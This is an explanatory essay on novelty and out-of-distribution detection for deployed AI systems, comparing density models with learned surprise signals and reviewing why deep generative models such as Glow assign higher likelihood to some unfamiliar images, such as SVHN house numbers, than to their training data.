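# Density estimation and learned surprise signals for detecting novel situations in deployed AI systems

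## What counts as a novel situation, and how can a system signal one?

Novelty detection is the area of machine learning that deals with recognising inputs unlike those a system was trained on. It matters for deployed AI systems because a trained model returns an answer for almost any input, often without warning that the input is unfamiliar. Researchers have built such warnings in two main ways. One is to model the distribution of the training data and flag inputs from regions where those data were scarce. The other is to train a component to output the warning directly.

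Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from UC Berkeley, gives a simple example. A robot learns to make coffee on worktops that hold only mugs and ingredients, but in deployment it finds a vase on the worktop. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data is compatible with all three, so the robot can't work out which is true. Its makers could add vases to the training data, but they can't add everything, and the world keeps changing after training ends. Plaut proposes that the robot recognise that the situation is unfamiliar and ask a person for help. Until help comes, it takes a safe fallback action instead of continuing the task, such as doing nothing. For this to work, some number inside the robot must rise when the vase comes into view.

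### Distributions, densities and shifts

Statisticians treat a training set as a sample from a *training distribution*, an unknown rule that determines how often each kind of input occurs. Where inputs are continuous quantities, such as pixel brightness, the distribution has a *density* p(x), a function that is high where examples cluster, is never negative, and integrates to 1 over all possible inputs. Integrating the density over a region gives the probability that an input falls there, so the density at a single point is not itself a probability. A *density model* estimates p(x) from the training data. The *likelihood* of an input is the density that the fitted model assigns to it, and researchers usually report its logarithm.

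Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, drew 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on (2, 2), in which the two coordinates tend to rise together. He fitted a Gaussian to the sample and computed −log p(x) at two places. The value was 2.229 at the fitted centre and 9.635 at (3, −2). The difference of 7.4 means that the fitted density is about 1,650 times lower at (3, −2). Neither coordinate is remarkable alone, since 3 lies one standard deviation from its average and −2 lies two from its own. Only the combination is rare, so checking each coordinate separately would have missed it.

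An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) otherwise. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of shift in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Under *semantic shift*, new kinds of thing appear, as when someone uploads a selfie to a food classifier. Under *covariate shift*, the same kinds of thing look different, as when a classifier trained on photographs of food is given a sketch of food. A detector should catch the selfie, since none of the classifier's labels would be right. For the sketch, the more usual question is whether the classifier still labels it correctly.

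*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the relation between inputs and correct answers can also change while the inputs stay the same. Inspecting the inputs will not reveal this kind of change. If somebody fills the sugar jar with salt, the robot's worktop may look exactly as it did in training, and the swap would not raise a score computed from the picture alone.

### From a score to a flag

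A *novelty score* is any number computed for an input that is meant to be higher the less familiar the input is. A developer picks a *threshold*, and the system flags any input that scores above it. The *false positive rate* is the share of familiar inputs that the system flags. *Recall* is the share of target inputs, here the unfamiliar ones, that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Conventions vary, and Yang and colleagues count familiar inputs as the positive class, so a "true positive" in their survey is a familiar input that the detector lets through.

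When novel inputs are rare, a detector with high recall and a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel, and the detector has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Out of 100,000 inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 novel ones and 4,995 familiar ones. About 98% of the flags would be false, and a person who had to respond to each one would soon start ignoring them.

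Dietterich points out that it is easier to set a threshold that limits false alarms than one that guarantees novel inputs are caught. A developer can hold false alarms to 5% using only familiar data, by scoring some held-out familiar inputs and setting the threshold at the 95th percentile. Guaranteeing that the system catches 95% of novel inputs requires knowing how novel inputs score, and usually nobody has a sample of those. Dietterich considers the false alarm rate at 95% recall the measure most relevant to AI safety, but without such a sample, a developer can't reliably set the threshold for that recall in advance.

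He and his colleagues have a partial way round this, using unlabelled data from deployment. If a share α of that data is novel, then the cumulative distribution of scores on novel inputs follows from the two distributions that one can measure:

F_novel(s) = [F_mixed(s) − (1 − α) F_familiar(s)] / α

The catch is α, which in general the data do not determine. Under reasonable assumptions one can estimate a lower bound for it.

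### Three senses of surprise

Many novelty scores are called surprise, but the word covers several different quantities. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022) collected 18 mathematical definitions in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*. They illustrate the problem with a person who expects a sunny morning and opens the curtains to fresh snow. The surprise might be that the expectation was wrong, or that the person should now trust the weather forecast less.

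*Shannon surprise* is the negative logarithm of the probability or density that a model assigned to an observation. Dietterich's −log p(x) is the Shannon surprise of the whole input, so density-based detection is an application of Shannon surprise.

*Prediction error* is the distance between what a model predicted and what it then observed, for instance the squared difference. If the model predicts a Gaussian of fixed width, −log p is the squared error multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, so the two measures rank observations identically. The rankings can differ when the width varies. For example, an error of two centimetres is more significant from a precise sensor than from a noisy one, although the squared error is the same.

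*Bayesian surprise* is how far an observation moves beliefs, where "beliefs" are the probabilities that a model assigns to its hypotheses h. A common way to measure the movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities after the observation and those before it:

Σ p(h | x) log [ p(h | x) / p(h) ]

Bayesian surprise and Shannon surprise can rank two observations in opposite orders. If a coin is known to be fair, heads has probability 1/2 and a Shannon surprise of 0.69 (in natural logarithms), but its Bayesian surprise is zero because it changes no belief about the coin. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, heads has probability 3/4 and a Shannon surprise of only 0.29, but its Bayesian surprise is about 0.06 because it raises the probability that the coin is two-headed from 1/2 to 2/3.

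*Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) objects that Shannon surprise uses unlikely events as a stand-in for unexpected ones. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) argues that Shannon surprise also conflates low probability with a gain in knowledge, and that Bayesian surprise shrinks as a system's beliefs become more certain, so a system with long experience may register little surprise when something changes. The same paper notes that both measures score one observation at a time. A sequence of observations can be unusual even when each observation is ordinary.

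Timing also matters for a robot about to act. The robot can score an input as soon as the image arrives, but it can measure surprise about an action's result only after acting, when it may already have broken something.

### Novelty, difficulty and ambiguity

A high score on any of these measures does not mean that the system is about to make a mistake, and a low score does not mean that it is safe. Novelty and difficulty vary separately. The coffee robot could meet all four combinations:

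| | Easy: the right action is clear | Hard: the right action is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A mug from the training set on a clear worktop | Two mugs from the training set that belong to different people and look identical from where the robot stands |
| **Novel** | The usual mug on a worktop painted a new colour | A vase next to the mug |

A thousand more pictures of the identical mugs from the same angle would not resolve the ambiguity, because the uncertainty is in the outcome itself. The uncertainty about the vase is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data, so a few examples of people's reactions to broken vases would resolve it.

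A classifier's uncertainty is easy to read off, but it is an unreliable novelty score. *Learning and the Unknown*, a 2019 survey, states that "uncertain is not unknown" and adds that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to the system. Dietterich encountered the problem of unknown inputs in a project that identified freshwater insects to assess the health of streams. The classifier covered 54 classes with roughly 90% accuracy, but the United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and field samples also contain pebbles, leaves and rubbish. In 2011, a simple estimate put the equal error rate for new species at 20%, which is the rate of both misses and false alarms at the threshold where the two are equal. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until someone dealt with the species it had no class for.

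A whole training set can also be ambiguous. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell a well-known parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in the training set stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to measure brightness instead. Dietterich told them of a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier sorted insects by the size of the air bubbles in the microscope slides because people had prepared the slides for different insects on different days.

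Ideally, the tank network would flag a photograph of a Soviet tank under cloud. But tanks and clouds are both familiar, so the photograph may be quite close to the training photographs in any general measure of similarity. The network lacks information about whether the label depends on the tank or the weather. Taylor and colleagues call the task of identifying such gaps, and asking the user only when necessary, *inductive ambiguity identification*. A novelty score is at best an indirect way to do this.

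### Nuisance novelty

The repainted worktop is an example of *nuisance novelty*, a real change that is irrelevant to the task. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) describes a camera that someone knocks over. The picture rotates, and the recognition system keeps detecting new activities even though the people are doing the same things as before.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) define nuisance novelty more strictly in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. Their definition uses *regret*, the extra loss from an action compared with the best action available. One can compute regret from the full state of the world or only from what the agent can observe, and they call a novelty a nuisance when the two values differ significantly. They call a change that leaves performance nearly intact *managed novelty*. The looser everyday sense of nuisance novelty, a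 new thing that does not matter, covers much of both categories.

Their experiment shows that a surprise signal may have little to do with harm. They took agents tuned to one set of physical constants in CartPole, a simulation in which a cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right, and ran them in worlds with other constants. When they changed the strength of the cart's push, the agent's predictions of the next state got worse, and larger changes made them worse still. A steady sideways force had the same effect on prediction. The sideways force also made the agent fail more often, whereas changing the push strength or gravity did not reduce its performance within wide limits. An alarm based on prediction error would therefore have gone off for the harmless change in push strength as well as for the harmful sideways force.

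Whether the harmless change should count as novel depends on the definition. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that SAIL-ON, a research programme of the American defence agency DARPA, counts a situation as novel if it breaks any assumption, stated or unstated, behind the agent's picture of its surroundings. Both changes to CartPole qualify. This definition seems too broad for safety, since a system that stops for every violated assumption will hardly ever work.

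Dietterich lists nuisance novelty among the main weaknesses of density estimation. The function p(x) describes every feature of the input without distinguishing those that matter to the task. To make a detector ignore irrelevant changes, someone has to list them. In the coffee robot's training data, the worktop never changed colour and no vase ever appeared, so nothing in the data indicates that new paint is harmless but a vase is a reason to stop. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding beforehand what matters to a task, because new states of the world can affect it in unpredictable ways.

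### The two designs

The choice between a density model and a learned signal depends partly on where that missing information should come from. A *learned surprise signal* is a novelty score from a component trained to produce it, using labels, prediction error or reward.

| | Density model | Learned surprise signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Training material** | Familiar inputs only | Familiar inputs, plus a target for the signal: labels on unfamiliar examples, the errors of a predictor, or rewards for stopping at the right time |
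| **Output** | A density p(x), used as −log p(x) | A number from the trained component, or a decision to stop |
| **Flag** | Raised when −log p(x) passes a threshold set on held-out familiar inputs | Raised when the number passes a threshold set the same way; under reward, the penalties for errors and for needless stops do the threshold's work |

Density estimation lets developers detect unfamiliar inputs without guessing what they will look like. The developer describes the familiar data as fully as possible and treats everything else as novel. The standard objection, which Dietterich takes from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, is that estimating density is harder than detecting novelty. A detector needs only a boundary around the familiar data, whereas a density estimate must be accurate at every point inside and outside that boundary. For classical methods, the amount of data required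 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Deep density models can handle images, but some rate certain unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones.

A learned signal can reflect what matters, because the person who chooses the labels or rewards can mark the vase and leave the paint unmarked, but the signal then depends on that choice. *Outlier exposure* trains a model on auxiliary examples chosen to represent unfamiliar inputs, so it provides direct evidence only about the kinds of unfamiliarity that someone thought to include. Signals based on prediction error don't need such examples, which makes them closer to density models than to labelled detectors. Like density models, they can also respond to nuisance novelty.

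### Where the proposals came from

Christopher Bishop gave a fairly clear early statement of the density design in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, a 1993 conference paper that became a journal article in 1994. It was difficult in industry to show that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use, and Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error. He proposed estimating the density of the training inputs and treating an output as less reliable where that density was low, and he tested the idea on the monitoring of oil flow. In *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, Roberts and Tarassenko (1994) built a mixture of Gaussians to represent the normal states of a system and flagged data that fell outside it. They used the method to find epileptic seizures in medical recordings. The name "OOD detection" is much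 more recent; Yang and colleagues date it to 2017.

Learned surprise has no comparable founding paper. It developed from several lines of work, at least one of them older than Bishop's. Dietterich points to Dean Pomerleau's self-driving van of 1992, whose neural network predicted the steering angle and also tried to reproduce the camera image. A poor reproduction suggested that the steering angle should not be trusted. Dietterich calls this principle "anomaly detection through failure", because the system is given a side task that it should fail when the input is strange. *Learning and the Unknown* reports that classifiers have also long been trained with an extra class for everything irrelevant, sometimes called a garbage class, but judges this insufficient for unknown inputs. The "knows what it knows" framework of Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) is closer to rewarded caution. It lets a learner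 defer to a human a limited number of times in exchange for not making mistakes.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues gave a safety motive for detecting novel situations. They imagined a cleaning robot that uses harsh factory chemicals on an office floor, or that meets an office pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. They wanted a model trained on a distribution p₀ and deployed on a different one, p*, to often perform well on p* and to detect when it is performing badly. Many existing methods assumed that the relation between inputs and answers stayed fixed while the inputs changed. That assumption can't be tested without labels from deployment, which the paper considers particularly dangerous because the resulting failures could be silent. Models of the full data distribution allow assumptions that are easier to test, but they are more fragile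 when the model family is wrong.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also discusses modelling only a system's errors, using the model and unlabelled data from the new distribution to estimate how often the model is wrong. This may be possible even where accurate prediction is hopeless, because a high estimate is then correct. The approach is similar in spirit to learned surprise and predates it, but it estimates an error rate over a distribution, and a robot facing one vase needs a flag for that one input.

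In the same year, Taylor and colleagues took the term "inductive ambiguity identification" from an agenda by Soares and Fallenstein (2014) and said that the underlying technical challenge was the same as Amodei's. They wanted stronger guarantees, such as a system making no significant mistakes after a certain period. They observed that a classifier that keeps probabilities over its own parameters could in principle be appropriately uncertain about the tank under cloud, provided it had a variable for the relevance of light, though getting the right variables is the hard part.

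Their formulation prompted online discussion about classifiers that can reliably answer "I don't know". On the forum LessWrong, the post *open category classification* proposed penalizing a classifier for the share of the input space it assigns to any known class, so that "dog" would cover only as much of the space as the examples of dogs required. Measuring that share for images is intractable, so the post suggested estimating it in the compressed representation of a second network. A reader asked why one could not simply train on many "none of the above" examples. The reply was that these would limit the known classes only along the dimensions the examples covered.

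## Why do density models rate some unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones?

Bishop's 1993 proposal assumed that a good density model would give unfamiliar inputs a low density. Researchers could not properly test this on images until deep networks made it practical to fit p(x) over thousands of pixel values. In 2018 several groups found that the assumption failed on some of the most widely used image datasets. They and others have since proposed explanations that differ on how far the failure extends beyond those datasets.

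### How deep models compute a likelihood

A *normalizing flow* is an invertible function f, built from neural networks, that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training adjusts f so that the z values of the training images follow a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The likelihood then has two terms:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is high when z lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second, the *volume term*, measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f spreads a small neighbourhood of x over a large region of z, that neighbourhood receives a large share of the probability, so the density at x is high.

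An *autoregressive model* such as PixelCNN puts the pixel values in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The likelihood of the image is the product of the predicted probabilities, p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) treats each image as generated from a few hidden variables z, so its likelihood is an average of p(x | z) over all possible z. Computing that average exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so a VAE approximates it using plausible values of z from a second network. Flows and autoregressive models compute the likelihood exactly.

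### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of dogs, trucks, horses and the like. They then computed its likelihoods for SVHN, which contains house-number images of the same size. They also trained a Glow on FashionMNIST, greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their version of Glow was small enough to fit on one graphics processor, but its score of 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 was nearly as good as the original Glow's 3.35.

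*Bits per dimension* is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389. FashionMNIST test images averaged 2.958 and MNIST digits 1.833. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher likelihood, so the gap was not caused by a few extreme images.

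A Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than its own training data. One trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, gave SVHN a much higher likelihood than its training data, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 modestly higher ones. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same effect on both of the original pairs. But the effect disappeared when Nalisnick and colleagues swapped the datasets, and a Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN.

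Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured what this does to a detector that flags low likelihoods. These are their AUROC figures for Glow:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC | AUROC with the datasets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.055 | 0.991 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.133 | 0.9996 |
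| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.691 | 0.529 |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.055 is far worse than guessing. Reversing it to flag high likelihoods would raise the AUROC to 0.945 for that pair but lower it to 0.009 for the swapped pair. A developer who doesn't know what the novel inputs will look like can't tell whether to flag high or low likelihoods.

Nalisnick and colleagues also tried several remedies. When they split Glow's likelihood into its two terms, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be for unfamiliar images, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount. They therefore trained a *constant-volume* Glow, in which the volume term is the same for every input, but SVHN still scored higher. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN scored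 higher throughout training.

The most extreme case was a uniform grey image, which scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, a far higher likelihood than photographs or house numbers received. Random noise scored 15.773, so the model did rate some unfamiliar inputs as unlikely. If something covered the coffee robot's camera and left a flat grey picture, a density model like this one might well rate that picture as the most familiar it had ever received.

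### Mean, variance and curvature

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap by approximating log p(x) near a point x₀ with a quadratic function. Let g be the gradient of log p at x₀ and let C be the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply log p curves there. Averaging the approximation over the new data and over the training data, then subtracting, gives

E_new[log p(x)] − E_train[log p(x)] ≈ g · (μ_new − μ_train) + ½ Tr[C (Σ_new − Σ_train)]

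Here μ is the mean of each dataset, Σ holds its variances and covariances around x₀, and Tr sums the diagonal of a matrix. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same mean, so the first term nearly vanishes when x₀ is that mean. The remaining term depends on the curvature and the difference in spread. Near a peak, log p curves downwards and C is negative, so data with less spread than the training data get a higher average likelihood.

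For the constant-volume Glow, the remaining term simplifies further. The volume term has no curvature, and the Gaussian log density always curves downwards. If the covariance matrices are diagonal, which amounts to ignoring correlations between pixels, only the variance in each colour channel matters. Summed over pixel positions, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the three channel variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The predicted advantage for SVHN is

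(1 / 2σ²) (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the flow's Gaussian and each α depends on the network's weights. Squares can't be negative, so the approximation predicts that SVHN will score at least as high whatever weights training arrives at. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

In a toy case that needs no approximation, the model is a standard normal distribution in every dimension, so log p(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2 for each dimension. For data with mean zero, the average of x² is the variance. Data of variance 1, which the model fits perfectly, therefore average −½ log 2π − 0.5 per dimension, while data of variance 0.25 average −½ log 2π − 0.125. The narrower data score 0.375 nats higher per dimension (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). Over the 3,072 values of a colour image, the difference is 1,152 nats, which corresponds to a density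 about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher.

The toy case also reproduces the asymmetry. If the model is fitted to the data of variance 0.25 instead, log p(x) falls by 2x² at a distance x from the centre. The log-likelihood of the wider data is then on average 1.5 nats per dimension lower than that of the training data, or 4,608 nats per image, so this model rates the wider data as very unlikely, whereas the model fitted to the wider data rated the narrower data as likely.

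Nalisnick and colleagues tested predictions of this explanation. They reduced the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN by moving every pixel towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose. ImageNet has the highest variance of the colour datasets they compared, and the model trained on it assigned higher likelihoods to the other datasets than to ImageNet itself. SVHN, which has the lowest variance, received the highest likelihood.

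They called the approximation crude, but there is a more serious objection to ignoring correlations. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, pointed out that a ball in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and a lower variance in each dimension, yet the two don't overlap. The image datasets were easy to separate too. A plane divided MNIST from FashionMNIST, and a network with three hidden units, given 30 summary features per image, correctly classified 99.1% of SVHN images and 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

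Just and Ghosal then fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to CIFAR-10, and its likelihoods separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 1.0. A masked autoregressive flow (MAF), which uses densely connected layers instead of convolutions, did equally well. They concluded that the problem came mainly from convolutional networks and coupling layers, the building blocks of models like Glow, and from the difficulty of training them.

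The general formula above still holds despite this objection, because the full matrix Σ includes the covariances. The simplified formula, which uses only channel variances, does not carry over to other models. Just and Ghosal's results on clothing and digits were less clear-cut. The Gaussian scored 0.865, a small MAF 0.918, a larger MAF only 0.735, and a still more flexible dense flow 0.5. Leaving out convolutions evidently does not solve the problem in general.

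### What the flows learn

Densities must integrate to 1, so a model can't raise the likelihood of every image at once. But training on photographs of faces need not lower the likelihood of house numbers. Given any model with a bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, Kirichenko and colleagues construct another model that has the same density on every training image and an arbitrarily high density on the unfamiliar ones. Tiny balls around the training images hold very little of the total probability, so the construction leaves the density inside them unchanged and moves the rest of the probability to the unfamiliar images. Both models have exactly the same training score, so which one is learned depends on the network's *inductive biases*, meaning the kinds of solution that its architecture and training procedure favour.

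They traced these biases to the *coupling layers* of Glow and a similar flow, RealNVP. Each layer hides part of its input and transforms it using the visible part:

y_hidden = (x_hidden + t) × exp(s)

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the visible values alone. The volume term of the likelihood is the sum of the s values, so training favours large ones. But a large s also magnifies the value in the bracket and pushes z away from the centre of the Gaussian, which lowers the Gaussian term. Both terms can be high only if −t closely predicts the hidden values, so that the bracket is near zero. An image therefore gets a high likelihood when the network can accurately predict its hidden pixels from its visible ones.

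The standard masks hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. In most images neighbouring pixels have similar values, whatever the subject. A network can learn from pictures of shirts that a pixel surrounded by black is probably black, and the same rule holds just as well for handwritten digits. Predicting pixels from their neighbours works best on images with large flat areas, such as house numbers and digits on plain backgrounds.

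Several experiments support this account. Kirichenko and colleagues visualised the predictions inside a small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST and found that it filled in the hidden pixels of MNIST digits well, although it had never trained on digits. The outlines of the input images were also still recognisable in the model's latent values, z. If the flow had encoded images by their content, we would expect these values to be more abstract.

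They then replaced the checkerboard with a mask that hid the top or bottom half of the image, so that hidden pixels no longer had visible neighbours. The first layer predicted its hidden half badly, but the second and third layers reconstructed theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothing could not work out the top of a digit from the bottom alone, but the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the second layer could use it. The researchers call this *co-adaptation*, and it gives the flow another way to predict pixels that is not specific to its training data.

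If these shortcuts cause the problem, removing them should reduce it. One experiment used a mask to make information about part of an image pass through several layers before any layer could use it to predict that part. This raised the average likelihood of FashionMNIST above that of MNIST. Adding a narrow bottleneck to the prediction networks had the same effect. For flows trained on CelebA, both changes narrowed the gap, but SVHN still had a slightly higher likelihood. This is decent evidence that the shortcuts contribute to the failure, but not that they fully explain it.

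The flows had the capacity to tell the datasets apart. A RealNVP trained to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of CelebA separated the two cleanly, but it still gave SVHN, which was not part of the training objective, about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. In another test, researchers took a RealNVP trained on CelebA, randomly redrew the z values for a square in the middle of various images, and converted the result back into pictures. The flow put a face in the square and left the surroundings almost untouched. It had evidently learned something about faces, but house numbers still scored higher.

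The largest improvement came from changing the input. Kirichenko and colleagues passed the images through an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet and fitted a RealNVP to the resulting 1,792 features. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.06 to 0.73, and every pair with CelebA or SVHN as the training data came close to 1. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the original images, so they argue that high dimensionality alone can't explain the failure on pixels. But the improvement depends on a network that had already learned from another large dataset which differences between images matter.

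It is less clear how far this account extends. In the published NeurIPS reviews (2020) of *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, a reviewer found some of the paper's conclusions too general, and the authors agreed to correct this. According to the final abstract, the work focuses on flows with coupling layers. PixelCNN has no coupling layers but fails on the same pairs. It predicts each pixel from earlier ones, so it could exploit the same local correlations, but experiments on flows can't establish that.

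Nalisnick's figures fit the idea of generic image knowledge rather well. A Glow model trained on house numbers assigns other house numbers 2.057 bits per dimension, and one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigns them 2.389. Apparently, a flow can learn from photographs of animals and vehicles most of what it needs to predict house numbers.

The variance explanation and the local-correlation explanation mostly predict that the same images will score too high. For example, the pixels in a flat grey picture are both close to the average and easy to predict from their neighbours. The predictions would differ for a picture that is half black and half white, because nearly every pixel is far from the average but identical to its neighbours. A low likelihood for that picture would favour the variance explanation, while a high likelihood would favour the local-correlation explanation.

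### Longer training and larger models

The evidence since 2018 mostly suggests that better density models do not make better detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) finds no strong association, across RealNVP models of various sizes trained on CelebA, between how well a model fits faces and how well it detects CIFAR-10 images. It also finds that a Diffusion Transformer, a much newer kind of image generator, can fail badly at the task.

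In *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, Montazeran and Köthe (2025) varied the length of training instead. They trained Glow for 250 epochs (passes through the data) on each of nine image datasets and compared the final model with versions saved earlier. Their main novelty score uses the size of the gradient of log p(x) with respect to each layer's parameters, rather than the likelihood itself. This size is roughly how much one training step on the input would change the model, and the score compares it with the sizes typical of familiar inputs.

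Partly trained models usually matched or beat fully trained ones on this score. After 10 epochs on SVHN, the AUROC for single images was between 0.956 and 0.985 against four other datasets, but after 250 epochs it had fallen to between 0.909 and 0.938. In some cases, the fully trained model was clearly better. The AUROC for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against ImageNet was 0.589 at 100 epochs and 0.700 at the end of training. For a model trained on ImageNet and tested against SVHN, it was 0.895 at 40 epochs and 0.999 at the end.

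The paper also reports that, using plain likelihood, a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.631 against a set of German traffic signs after 50 epochs, and 0.550 when fully trained. Montazeran and Köthe attribute this drop to the likelihoods of the two datasets overlapping more as training continues. They also suggest that detection relies mainly on low-level features such as colours and textures, which models learn early, so later training would improve the generated pictures without improving detection.

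These results weaken the idea that the models simply need more training. They are hard to apply, though, because the best stopping point ranged from the 1st epoch to the 150th depending on the dataset, and a developer without examples of novel inputs has no obvious way to find it. The results also don't contradict the earlier finding that early stopping fails for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since that finding concerned plain likelihood on a different pair of datasets.

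Researchers still treat the effect as an open problem. Kim (2026) proposes another remedy for flows in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (August 2026) identifies the effect as what limits the reliability of likelihood scores.

### Why tables of measurements rarely show the effect

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested two tables of physics measurements, with 15 and 50 columns, training a RealNVP on one class at a time. The other class always got a lower average likelihood, with AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.88. But these are only two datasets, and without results from other detectors, we can't tell whether the 0.71 reflects a(n) weak detector or a hard dataset.

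Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran a much larger test, comparing the likelihood of a simple flow with 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. They count a failure as counterintuitive only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and each one that does wins by a clear margin. This definition is meant to exclude datasets that are hard for every detector.

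The flow did not generally rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones. It had the highest mean AUROC of all the methods, 0.858 against 0.836 for the runner-up. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, yeast, where it scored 0.465 and 8 of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5.

The definition is lenient because a single detector that barely beats the flow is enough to meet it. On yeast, 7 detectors beat the flow, one of them by 0.0002. The largest margin by which any detector beat the flow on any of the 47 tabular datasets is more informative. It was 0.166, far smaller than the gap on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where Glow scores about 0.06 and other methods exceed 0.9.

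Kim and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is the number of dimensions. Write P for the familiar distribution, Q for the novel one, and H for *entropy*, the average Shannon surprise of a distribution under its own density. If the model matches P exactly, then

E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Novel inputs score higher on average when the familiar data's extra entropy exceeds the divergence. In the toy case, with Gaussian data, the familiar data have 0.693 nats more entropy per dimension and the divergence is 0.318, which gives the same 0.375 as before. If the dimensions are independent and alike, the gap grows in proportion to their number. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 columns, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values.

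One experiment tested whether high dimensionality causes the reversal by training a RealNVP on images reduced to a smaller number of roughly independent components. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and SVHN as the novel data, the AUROC was 0.084 with 1,024 components and 0.349 with 30. With CelebA as the familiar data, it rose from 0.121 to 0.471. Reducing the dimensions made the failure milder, but all the scores stayed below 0.5 even with 30 components, which is fewer dimensions than many tabular datasets have. High dimensionality seems to amplify the reversal more than it creates it.

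The second reason is correlation between features, which recalls Kirichenko's argument. Strongly correlated data vary in far fewer independent ways than there are columns or pixels. The estimated number of independent ways, called the *intrinsic dimension*, was 11 for CIFAR-10, or 0.4% of its 3,072 values. It was at most 2% of the total for each of the four image datasets, but between 39% and 81% for four of the tabular datasets. The columns of a table often measure quite different things, so a flow can't predict one from its neighbours as easily as it can predict a pixel. High-dimensional or strongly correlated tables, such as genomic data, are exceptions that the paper discusses separately.

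They also tested ten sets of features that pretrained networks had extracted from images and text, and again found no case that met their definition. The flow beat the other deep detectors on nine of the ten, though on some of those nine it still detected little. Its AUROC was 0.953 on the CIFAR-10 features, but only 0.584 on those from SVHN and 0.501 on those from a set of film reviews.

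## Would a perfect density model be enough?

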